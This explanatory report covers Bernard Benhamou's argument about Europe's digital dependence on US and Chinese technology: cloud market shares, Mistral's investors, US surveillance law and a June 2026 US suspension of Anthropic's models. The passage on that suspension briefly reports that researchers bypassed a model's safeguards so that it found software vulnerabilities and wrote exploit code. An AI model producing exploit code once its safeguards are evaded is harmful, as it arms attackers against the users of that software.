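# Bernard Benhamou on US and Chinese dominance in AI and Europe's strategic dependence

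## Benhamou's career and his argument

Bernard Benhamou is a French specialist in internet governance and the secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique (ISN), an association that works on digital sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the European Union, to make its own decisions about the digital technology it depends on. Benhamou argues that Europe is losing this ability to American and Chinese technology powers and that artificial intelligence speeds up the loss. He also argues that European regulation will fail unless Europe has large technology companies of its own. He makes this case mostly in French, and his words appear here in translation.

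### Career

According to *Bernard Benhamou*, his biography on the French news site Atlantico, Benhamou advised the French delegation to the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society from 2003 to 2006. Governments at the summit argued over who should run the internet. From 2007 to 2013 he was the French government's interministerial delegate for internet use. In that post he founded Proxima Mobile, a portal of mobile services for citizens, and coordinated the first European ministerial conference on the internet of things. He teaches internet governance at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

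In 2006, at the end of the UN talks, Benhamou and a colleague from the prime minister's office published an article in the journal *Politique étrangère*. Twenty years later, he read out its closing lines under oath before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2026) records the passage, in which they predicted that the basic instruments of sovereignty would soon become inseparable from "the tools of technological power". Benhamou said that the passage contains the first known use of "digital sovereignty", and that most experts at the time considered the idea close to science fiction. The claim to have been first is his own, though interviewers repeat it. The introduction to Souveraine.tech's *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés* (2022), for example, calls him the father of the term.

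Benhamou helped set up the ISN in 2014 and 2015. At an earlier hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2020), he described it as a non-profit association of academics, entrepreneurs and others. Speaking to Souveraine.tech in 2022 about a European Commission telecoms contract, he called himself an activist in the field, not a witness.

### The argument, step by step

Benhamou starts from Europe's reliance on foreign technology. He usually cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission on European competitiveness for the figure that about 80 percent of the technology Europe uses comes from elsewhere. In cloud computing, he points to the hyperscalers, the very large providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He blames Europeans for much of this reliance. He told the 2026 inquiry that the French state talks about sovereignty while it hosts its health data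 platform with Microsoft and equips its domestic intelligence service with software from the American company Palantir. When he called the government's record "mixed", a minister's adviser corrected him and called it "schizophrenic".

AI makes this reliance matter more because it reaches into every industry. Benhamou made a similar point about online platforms in 2020, telling deputies that the hotel group Accor had never imagined a worldwide competitor like Airbnb, which for years owned no rooms. In 2026 he said that AI would be part of everything states and companies do, and of how citizens encounter public debate. Entering the field is also expensive, because training and running AI models requires chips and data centres. He dismissed the six-million-dollar budget of the Chinese developer DeepSeek because, he said, the technical platform behind its model was worth billions.

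From there he argues that foreign suppliers, and the governments that have power over them, can extract money, data and obedience from Europe. In 2025 he called the cloud a sort of tax on European industry. The data includes French health records on Microsoft's servers, which are within reach of Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law is extraterritorial, meaning that the state applies it to its companies' activities abroad. Benhamou also told the inquiry that European governments do not enforce their own rules against American companies partly because they fear a kill switch, the power of a foreign government or company to cut a customer off from a digital service.

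Benhamou's argument depends mainly on the claim that any regulation "will be circumvented or inapplicable" without an industrial policy behind it and companies able to stand up to the American and Chinese giants. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, doubted this. She said that American companies operating in Europe already fall under European law, so the problem might be enforcement: heavy lobbying, Ireland's dependence on the companies it hosts, slow procedures and fines that are too small. Benhamou agreed that political will was lacking. He added that the EU had never imposed the most severe penalties available under its two main platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and that the only real sanction would be European competitors.

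That answer does not fully meet the objection, and some of his own examples count against it. He often cites the EU's decision in the early 2000s to stop two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, from merging their aircraft engine businesses. Europe already had its own aviation giant, Airbus, so the case could support either side. India's ban on TikTok, which he also praised, is harder to reconcile with his answer, since he did not suggest that India needed a rival to TikTok before it could act. He conceded as much when he said that Europe can contain American and Chinese companies only by a ban or a forced separation. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a government with no alternative supplier will hesitate to enforce a rule if the supplier, or the supplier's government, can retaliate by withdrawing the service.

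Benhamou concludes that Europe needs an industrial policy to produce European champions, companies large enough to compete worldwide and subject to European law. Chatelain again objected, saying that a European giant might well become a monopolist. She cited the oil company Total, a French champion that she said the state could not control while prices soared. Benhamou accepted that European giants would probably bring the same problems of monopoly and tax avoidance, but he said Europe could contain them because they would not have a hostile foreign government behind them. His case for champions therefore depends a good deal on how hostile foreign governments are.

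### The 2025 report and the three risks

In spring 2025 the ISN published its fullest treatment of AI, a report whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence: challenges and prospects for human rights in Europe". It produced the report with IDFRights, a digital rights institute headed by Jean-Marie Cavada, a former member of the European Parliament. Szczepanski (2025), in *The transparency of AI algorithms could soon become an imperative*, wrote that the report was meant to inform French and European institutions about regulation and a European industrial policy for AI. *Artificial intelligence*, by BeTomorrow, a technology company that contributed to the report, outlines its contents. The dangers it lists include algorithmic surveillance, the manipulation of opinion, violations of social rights, threats to cultural creation and dependence on foreign technology. The recommendations cover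 regulation, training, responsible innovation and public governance, and are meant to support a "third European path".

Benhamou presented the report, whose title refers to human rights, to deputies on 4 March 2025 as an argument about industry. He said Europe is a target both because its well-structured data can train other people's AI systems and because those systems can then influence European minds. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025), he named three risks. The economic risk is dependence, or even vassalage. The strategic risk covers the use of AI on the battlefield and hybrid warfare, by which he meant outside attempts to destabilise Europe. The political risk is that someone else gains control over public debate.

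To illustrate the political risk, Benhamou said that for 400 dollars a month an automated system can plan and run a campaign to influence an election, answering people on social networks with no human involved. A Russian troll farm used to need hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions for the same work. He told deputies that the example came from the report, but he did not say who had built such a system or where anyone had run it. In April 2026 he repeated the figure, again without a source. If the figure is right, propaganda has become cheap, which is serious in itself, but the figure measures only the cost of producing and sending messages, not how many voters change their minds.

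His other example addresses that gap. At the 2026 hearing Nicolas Bonnet, a Green deputy, said he could see why falling behind in medical or military AI would hurt, but he was not convinced that a race for everyday chatbots decides who dominates the world. Benhamou replied that a recent study in *Nature* had found large language models four times more effective than a traditional political campaign at changing an opinion. He gave no title or authors and didn't say what the researchers had measured. Without that measure, the ratio means little. A fourfold advantage over a campaign that persuades almost nobody is still small, and a shift that people report just after a conversation may not last until they vote. Both numbers therefore remain Benhamou's claims, and the economic part of his argument doesn't depend on either.

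In the same 2025 debate he called "alignment" the real problem with AI. In AI research the word usually refers to making a system do what its designers or users intend, and the difficulty is largely technical. Benhamou uses it for AI that fits European principles and values, which he says differ from American and Chinese ones. A model that does exactly what a company in California wants might therefore still be misaligned in his sense. He thinks training data matters less than the choices developers make when they build the data into a model, so he wants developers that are large enough, and free enough of American shareholders, to make those choices themselves. Alignment is thus another reason for an industrial policy in his argument. He did not say which European values a model should follow when Europeans disagree.

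### Vassalage and "digital colony"

Benhamou describes Europe's condition as *vassalisation*, or vassalage, meaning that foreign technology suppliers constrain its economy and politics. He used the word in both the 2025 debate and the 2026 hearing, where he spoke of "this vassalage that people talk about so much". The word suits his argument because a vassal keeps its own government and laws but owes service to someone stronger, and Benhamou complains that Europe writes elaborate laws it does not dare to apply.

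The description of Europe as a "colony" should not be attributed to Benhamou, because none of the sources cited here shows him using it in his own voice. In an interview with Annales des Mines (2019), he said that Europe had been placed in a situation of vassalage, to the point of becoming a "digital colony of two other continents", but he was approvingly quoting Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly, whom he credited at once. In 2022 he said that Europe had let the big American technology companies "colonise" its largest businesses, a remark about those businesses rather than the continent. "Colonie numérique" is also listed as a keyword for Atlantico's *IA américaines vs chinoises* (2026), an article under his name, but this does not show that he used the term himself.

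The image of Europe as a digital colony predates Benhamou's use of it. In a 2013 report for the French Senate, Morin-Desailly asked whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. The foreign-policy institute Ifri (2021) contrasted the "digital colony" reading with a more nuanced one that stressed the European Commission's new activism. In April 2022, two Sciences Po research centres held a seminar titled *La décolonisation numérique de l'Europe* (OFCE, 2022).

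The term "vassalage" has since become common too. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, looks for a third way between total technological sovereignty, which he considers an illusion, and resignation to a "brutal" vassalage. The inquiry that heard Benhamou filed its report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (2026), in July. The military-affairs site Theatrum Belli announced it as a portrait of a "vassalised" France.

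### From two models to three empires

Benhamou has hardly changed the remedies he proposes since 2019, though his account of the danger has changed much more. In 2019 he already wanted an industrial policy and public purchasing that favours small innovative companies.

In the 2019 interview, Benhamou said Europe had to keep an equal distance from two models. One was American "surveillance capitalism", the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that make money from their users' personal data. The other was China's social credit system, which he described as scoring citizens' behaviour and restricting their freedoms when the score falls too low. He thought the American danger came mainly from companies and their business models. He also saw an opportunity for European companies to sell technology that protects privacy after the scandals over Edward Snowden's revelations and Cambridge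 Analytica.

He was harsher in 2020, when he told deputies that Europeans were "the prey" in the contest over 5G networks. As evidence, he cited a statement by William Barr, then US attorney general, that America and its allies should take majority stakes in the equipment makers Nokia and Ericsson, which is a predatory but commercial aim. In the 2022 interview he was milder again, saying that the Americans were not at fault for the taxes their companies avoid in Europe and were only exploiting Europe's strategic mistakes.

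By March 2025 he was naming China and Russia as sources of destabilisation and said the United States might "unfortunately" join them. Thirteen months later he included the United States without qualification, telling the 2026 inquiry that for the first time in its history Europe was the target of three empires (China, Russia and the United States) that shared the aim of weakening it politically and democratically.

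He offered some support for the American part of this. Former colleagues at the State Department had told him of an order to block the application of European digital laws, and the day before the hearing NATO's existence had come into question. Nobody else can check what his former colleagues told him in private. Such an order would also be consistent with a government that wants to protect its companies' profits and does not much care what happens to European democracy. The claim that three governments share an aim is stronger still, and he gave no evidence for it at the hearing. Chatelain accepted the description anyway, and added that some European actors might want to weaken the Union from inside.

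His argument holds only if the American government is willing to use European dependence against Europe. That can be true whatever China and Russia want, so the three empires do not have to share a purpose.

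## Market figures and Mistral's American partners

Benhamou's argument depends on market concentration, because Europe has little to fear from a hostile supplier it can easily replace. The few figures he cites are market shares for cloud computing and two numbers from the Draghi report. He also disputes the budget that made DeepSeek famous. His example of a European AI company at risk is Mistral AI, a Paris developer whose American investors, he fears, could move it to the United States.

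### Cloud computing

In March 2025 Benhamou told deputies that the three leading American cloud companies held 77 percent of the European market, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 3e séance du mardi 4 mars 2025* (2025). Thirteen months later, at the inquiry, he put the hyperscalers' share at 72 percent. The five-point difference probably does not reflect a real loss of market share by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A real decline would weaken his claim that European dependence is getting worse.

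The 72 percent figure matches one from Synergy Research Group, which measures cloud revenues. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reported it alongside a 167 percent rise in European providers' revenues since 2017. Those revenues had more than tripled by 2024, according to Synergy's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), so the 72 percent must be the older measurement and 70 percent the newer one. Benhamou named no source for his 77 percent, which is well above anything in Synergy's series. That series starts at 66 percent in the third quarter of 2020 (Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers suffer market share losses*) and reaches 69 percent by the second quarter of 2021 (Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*). The most likely explanation is that he changed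 sources between the two hearings.

A two-point change within Synergy's own series doesn't mean much either, because the firm puts the European providers' 2017 share at 27 percent in one release and 29 percent in another. It is clearer that European providers lost about half their share by 2022 and have held roughly 15 percent since. They still grew quickly, in a market that grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to 61 billion euros. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

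Benhamou's figures may understate the dependence. Synergy reported in 2020 that smaller American and Asian companies held the part of the market that did not belong to the three hyperscalers or to European companies. If that is still true, non-European companies hold about 85 percent of the market.

These figures depend on what counts as cloud. While questioning a later witness, Chatelain said European companies spend 264 billion euros on cloud, more than four times Synergy's total. The two totals can hardly cover the same market, so a share of Synergy's can't simply be applied to hers.

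### The 80 percent and the four companies

Benhamou applies Draghi's 80 percent figure to all the technology Europe uses, but Draghi's report says only that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Benhamou's wording also covers trains, aircraft and machine tools, many of which are made in Europe. The foreign countries in the report also include Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which have not been accused of wanting to weaken European democracy.

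The same figure has since appeared in other claims. Chatelain told one witness that France and Europe depend on non-European companies for 80 percent of cloud services, which is close to what Synergy's data imply. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the same inquiry that Europe imports 80 percent of its digital services from the hyperscalers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). By that account, the three hyperscalers would have a larger share of all digital services than Synergy estimates they have of the cloud alone.

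Benhamou correctly repeats Draghi's other figure, that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European. The figure shows how rarely Europe produces giants, but it is a poor measure of dependence because it counts every company equally. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that manufacturers need for advanced chips. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped found Mistral and holds shares in it, told the Assemblée nationale that ASML and 5G equipment are the two pieces of technology that Europeans still control and should defend with all their strength (*Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

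### Computing power, chips and models

Benhamou gives no figure for Europe's share of compute, meaning AI chips and data centres. Mensch told the inquiry that a gigawatt of capacity costs about 50 billion dollars over five years. Mistral, which says it has the largest computing cluster in France, often builds at around 40 megawatts. It has a 25-megawatt site in Sweden, plans an 80-megawatt one in France for 2027, and hopes to reach a gigawatt by the end of the decade.

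O put annual investment by Amazon's cloud business at about 100 billion euros. At Mensch's price, that would pay for roughly two gigawatts a year, twice what Mistral hopes to have in total by 2030. The comparison is rough because Amazon doesn't spend all of that money on AI, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Building data centres in Europe doesn't guarantee European control of them. France has surplus electricity, and Mensch worries that American companies will take most of it within two years because they can afford to build before they have customers. European law requires neutral access to the grid, so a government can't simply reserve the power for a French company. Mensch said that part of Campus IA, a data-centre project of more than a gigawatt south-east of Paris, will supply the hyperscalers, although a map of data centres would count all of it as European.

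The dependence is clearest in chips. O spoke of Nvidia's "complete domination" and said that only the American technology giants have the money to challenge it. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired Mensch's hearing, introduced Mistral as an exception among model developers, with its main competitors all coming from outside Europe. Mensch didn't dispute this, and said in his opening statement that Europe obviously could not compete without depending on foreign companies. He wants Europe to make and export enough of its own technology to have something to bargain with.

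### DeepSeek's six million dollars

In 2025 Benhamou called DeepSeek's advertised budget of six million dollars "totally misleading". A budget that small would count against the argument that only giants can afford AI. He said the company had received massive and secret subsidies through access to gigantic computing resources, and had developed its system by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. He also said analysts saw DeepSeek more as a success in communication than as a major technical breakthrough.

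DeepSeek claimed less than the publicity around it suggested. In its technical report on the V3 model, the company put the cost of chip time for training at about 5.6 million dollars, based on an assumed rental rate, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Benhamou is right that nobody could build such a model from nothing for six million dollars. But a company can own machines worth billions and spend only millions running them for a few weeks, so the two figures don't conflict. He gave the deputies no evidence for the secret subsidies.

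His point about distillation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If a developer can catch up by learning from a rival's model, catching up is cheaper than he suggests, and Europeans could do it too. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, asked Mensch whether distillation had let the Chinese make up time. Mensch said that Mistral uses it heavily to turn its own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that distillation cuts costs but doesn't make up lost time. That answers only part of the question, because a company that distils someone else's model avoids paying to develop the large one.

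Mistral was an early example of building competitive AI models with few resources. In March 2024, the economist Rémi Bourgeot noted in *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit* that just over thirty employees had produced models that rivalled those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. By May 2026, Mistral had a thousand employees and was spending a billion euros a year on research and development, after raising a good deal of outside money.

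### Mistral's partners and owners

Mensch and two other researchers with experience at large American companies founded Mistral in April 2023. Its first deal with Microsoft came ten months later. Microsoft invested $16.3 million, agreed to distribute the new Mistral Large model through its Azure cloud and let Mistral use Azure's computers, according to *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio*. The Associated Press's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft had its own motive, since the partnership could reduce its reliance on OpenAI.

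The reaction in France was out of proportion to the sum. At the six-billion-dollar valuation Mistral reached that May, 16.3 million dollars would buy less than 0.3 percent of the company. People were upset because Mistral had made its name with open models, which anyone can download and modify, and was now selling a closed one through an American giant. Assemblée nationale records show that a deputy asked the government what it thought of the company's "renunciation" of open source. Bourgeot called the outcome a strategic setback for Europe, though he blamed the shortage of European funding and customers more than the company's managers. He also wrote that the partnership buried the dream of an open, independent European AI "for the time being". He was right to add that qualification, because Mistral has since returned to open models and now builds its own data centres.

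Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and designs the chips it uses. The two are also partners in Campus IA, which the French government presented at its AI summit in February 2025. Arnaud Saint-Martin, the deputy for the area, told the inquiry that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had put 35 billion euros into the project. Mensch described Mistral's part as very minor, saying it had a tiny stake and planned to rent some of the space.

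The Dutch company ASML made the largest investment of 2025, contributing 1.3 billion euros to a 1.7-billion-euro round (ASML, 2025). The round valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML became the main shareholder, with 11 percent, according to École Polytechnique (2025), where two of the founders studied. ASML's finance chief took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Capital Brief.

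Microsoft returned in July 2026 on different terms, agreeing to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe without taking a new stake, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Azure customers will be able to build software on Mistral's data centres in France, and Microsoft will offer more of Mistral's models in its own products. The deal came a month after the American government paused foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. That pause gave European customers a new reason to want an alternative.

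In 2024 Mistral used Microsoft's computers, but now Microsoft is paying for Mistral's, which gives the French company revenue and some leverage with Microsoft. It also exposes Mistral to the loss of a very large customer, and Mensch declined to give the details that would show how much damage that would do. Customers who come in through Azure will still rely on Microsoft for part of the service.

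The latest funding round followed in September 2026. Mistral AI announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised three billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, with Samsung Electronics of South Korea as lead investor. One of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission set up this fund, with about five billion euros, so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined as shareholders. The American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed invested again, as did Nvidia. Microsoft was not among the investors that Mistral listed.

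### Could American investors move Mistral?

Benhamou has made the relocation argument at least twice. In March 2025 he told deputies in general terms that a company whose shareholders' agreement rests massively on American corporate money could be forced to move to the United States "at any time". In April 2026 he named Mistral, saying that Europe lacks investors of international size, so its great successes take American capital and risk relocation through "a shareholders' agreement about which we know nothing". He did not discuss Microsoft's or Nvidia's dealings with Mistral on either occasion. Nor did he mention in April 2026 that ASML had become Mistral's main shareholder almost seven months earlier.

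A shareholders' agreement, a private contract among a company's owners, can matter more than the size of anyone's stake. Such agreements often let investors veto major decisions. Some contain a drag-along clause, which obliges the remaining shareholders to sell once a specified majority has accepted an offer. American funds couldn't use a veto to move Mistral, because a veto can only block decisions. They could use a drag-along clause to do so if the threshold were low enough or if the contract gave them a separate vote. New investors can also make a move a condition of their funding, and a company running out of cash may accept.

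In May 2026, Chatelain asked Mensch whether the Americans could buy Mistral tomorrow. Mensch answered that venture capital firms held less than 30 percent of the capital, that Mistral turns down would-be buyers, and that it intends to go public eventually. He said he would have been delighted to take European investors, "but there weren't any". He conceded that part of the profit on Mistral will go to the United States through the American funds.

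O made a more general argument the next day. He said that taking foreign money need not mean giving up sovereignty, because Mark Zuckerberg owns 21 percent of his company and nobody doubts that he controls it. The example counts against Benhamou's position, but it also weakens Mensch's reassurance. If 21 percent can be enough to control a company, "less than 30 percent" doesn't show that the venture firms lack control. Control depends on votes, and Mistral did not publish a breakdown of them when it announced its latest round. O and Mensch also both have a financial interest in the answer.

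The best public evidence on who controls Mistral is a company statement from September 2025, reported by the news agency AFP, that the founders together kept majority control. That made a forced move unlikely at the time, but the position may have changed since. Investing three billion euros at a valuation of 21 billion buys about 14 percent of a company, so if the founders had owned just over half the shares before such an investment, they would own about 43 percent after it. They could still hold most of the votes if their shares carry extra voting rights, which would matter more if the company listed on a stock exchange.

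Mistral's customer base is another reason to doubt the relocation scenario. Mensch said Mistral earns about 75 percent of its revenue in Europe. The company markets itself to governments, banks and the French armed forces as a supplier that leaves them in control. Investors who moved it to California would destroy much of the value they had paid for, though a buyer who mainly wanted the engineers might not mind.

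On the known facts, Benhamou has identified a possible danger but has not shown that it is likely. He is right that outsiders can't read the agreement. But the visible American leverage over Mistral comes from its need for Nvidia's chips, which Washington could restrict without owning any shares.

### Concentration and coercion

Synergy's figures show that three companies dominate the European cloud market, and that a customer who leaves one will probably move to another. They don't measure how long a hospital or ministry would need to move its data elsewhere, and they can't be used to predict whether an American government would ever order a supplier to cut off their service. A small supplier can do great damage if its customer has no substitute, while a dominant one may have too much revenue at stake to cut customers off.

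O gave the inquiry an example of American dependence on foreign suppliers. No American company supplies 5G network equipment, he said, so all American communications, including those of the armed forces, pass through base stations made by Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. The United States depends on these suppliers more completely than Europe depends on the hyperscalers, yet few people in Washington worry about Sweden and Finland. Neither country has shown any wish to exploit its position, and the United States could retaliate in many ways if one did. Europe is in a weaker position in the cloud to the extent that it has no comparable means of retaliation.

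## Cases in which foreign control was used

A foreign government with power over a technology supplier can use that power to read a customer's data or cut off the customer's service. Benhamou often mentions the two together, but they depend on different laws and do different damage. If an intelligence agency copies a hospital's files, the software keeps working and the hospital may never find out, whereas it would notice the loss of its software within minutes.

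### How American law reaches data in Europe

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from providers. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. A secret court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but it does not approve each target. Analysts then choose foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States, and the government directs a provider to hand over the communications linked to, for example, a target's email address. The provider can challenge the directive before the secret court, but otherwise it must comply and keep the directive secret.

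The CLOUD Act of 2018 mainly serves criminal investigators. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. To obtain the contents of an account, a prosecutor gets a warrant from an American judge by showing probable cause and serves it on the company. The company must produce whatever data it controls, wherever the server is. As the blog post *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* points out, a company can contest a warrant only on limited grounds. It can use the Act's own procedure for objecting only if the warrant conflicts with the laws of a country that has signed a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign.

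Both laws apply according to who controls the data, so a data centre near Paris offers little protection if an American company runs it. China has a comparable power under its 2017 intelligence law, as a witness told the Assemblée nationale inquiry.

In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States, partly because of Section 702. But in September 2025 a lower EU court upheld the agreement's replacement, rejecting a challenge by Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman.

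### The Health Data Hub and Palantir

Benhamou's standard example of a strategic mistake is the Health Data Hub, a French state platform that gathers health records for research. It has run on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2019. Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Microsoft could access the data "massively" if the American authorities asked.

The legal route to the records exists, but "massively" goes further than what is publicly known about how Section 702 and the CLOUD Act work. Section 702 collection starts from a particular foreign target and an identifier such as an email address, and a CLOUD Act warrant requires a criminal case. The platform also removes patients' names before researchers use the records. These obstacles are not absolute, since a determined analyst can often re-identify a patient from dates and diagnoses. Encryption gives only partial protection, because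 the computers must decrypt the records to analyse them.

In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever occurred and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded. Because outsiders can't check a claim about secret orders, his first answer damaged Microsoft more than his assurances helped it.

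Officials originally defended the choice of Microsoft by saying that, when they built the platform, no French provider offered the same tools with the necessary health-data certification. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that it could not rule out American access, but it declined to suspend the platform because researchers were using it against Covid-19. A month later the health minister promised to leave Microsoft within two years, but the state missed that deadline by a wide margin. According to Brussels Signal (2025), a Senate report that year accused the state of a "political fault" for giving essential data infrastructure to American companies despite repeated warnings.

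A 2024 law requires the state to protect its most sensitive data from access by non-European governments. But the platform was still on Azure in early February 2026, when three ministers had to decide whether to move it in a single step, according to *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a teaching case on the gap between what laws require and what gets carried out. None of the sources cited here shows that the data has since been moved off Azure.

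Benhamou considers the French domestic intelligence service's use of Palantir perhaps more serious. Palantir's software helps analysts connect information from many databases, and the CIA's investment fund was an early backer of the company. He called it a delusion to think that a non-disclosure agreement could withstand a request from the National Security Agency. He also said that data could leave a supposedly closed system through updates or visits by engineers. That is technically plausible, but he offered no evidence that it had happened. In June 2026, the economy minister Roland Lescure said France was "unplugging" Palantir from the service in favour of the French company ChapsVision, in answer to a question from the deputy Albertini (*Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, 2026).

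### China and the Exchange servers

Benhamou's Chinese example is the hacking of Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their email. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in the program to break into tens of thousands of servers around the world. The United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but China denied involvement. Benhamou interprets the operation as a search for data to train AI.

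Some American officials and researchers raised the same possibility at the time, but nobody has published evidence that the stolen email trained a model. Microsoft said that the group it first identified usually targeted law firms, defence contractors, think tanks and infectious disease researchers, which looks like ordinary espionage. The large number of servers hacked seems to fit Benhamou's reading better, but it doesn't show what the first group wanted, because several other groups used the same flaws, some before Microsoft released its patches.

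Whatever the motive, the case has little to do with control over a supplier. The hackers used flaws in Microsoft's email software to break into servers that customers ran themselves, and they didn't need a Chinese law or a Chinese company to do it. Microsoft's own cloud email was not vulnerable to these flaws. A European email program with similar flaws would have been just as exposed.

### The International Criminal Court

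Benhamou told the inquiry in April 2026 that the kill switch was "not hypothetical", but his only example was the case of a *magistrat* of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He did not name the person, and the French word covers both prosecutors and judges, so he may have meant either of two people.

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both statements can be true, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service, but they don't establish whether Microsoft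 or the court disconnected him.

The other is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who had issued the warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant. The United States sanctioned him in August 2025. Tamma and Moens (2026) reported in *America's tech kill-switch* that he was not wholly surprised to become a target, but the reach of the sanctions shocked him. He has described losing accounts with companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal.

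American sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to anyone on the sanctions list, so the companies close those accounts themselves. No official has to order the closure of a particular judge's account. Sanctions can also affect a whole country. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would close its Venezuelan customers' accounts because of an American executive order, but it reversed the decision within weeks after the US government granted it a licence.

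### The June 2026 order

Benhamou had no example involving AI in April, but he had one ten weeks later. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was available to everyone. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix flaws in software.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was legally a licence requirement, meaning Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission before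 letting a foreign national use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models remained available.

French accounts of who lost access are often inaccurate. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes a suspension "for non-US users". Albertini told the National Assembly that Washington had made Anthropic reserve the models for Americans. The order was meant to do this, but Americans lost access too. Lescure replied, more accurately, that Washington had in practice made companies worldwide, including American ones, do without the models.

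The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

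The US government began to treat foreigners and Americans differently on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, or to their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than a hundred companies and institutions, all American, were to get the model back (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). That day OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to about twenty "trusted partners" from a list the government had approved. The newsletter Cafetech, in *La troublante volte-face américaine sur l'IA*, said the partners were very likely all American and criticised the criteria as opaque.

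Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, a little under three weeks after the shutdown. Under his conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, DW reported. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and computing power for research. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because on 30 June the company was still working with the government to extend access to them.

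The legal basis was new and is open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also long held in its published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. It relied in part on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the requirement to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

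### Benhamou's response and the Dutch veto

Benhamou's article on the restrictions, *IA : après les restrictions de modèles* (Atlantico, 2026), appeared on the morning of 30 June, shortly before Lutnick lifted them. Its full title also mentions permissions that depend on who the customer is and "arbitrariness made in Washington", a fair description of the 26 June list. The introduction connects the American "kill switch" on AI with FISA and the CLOUD Act, and repeats his call for industrial champions.

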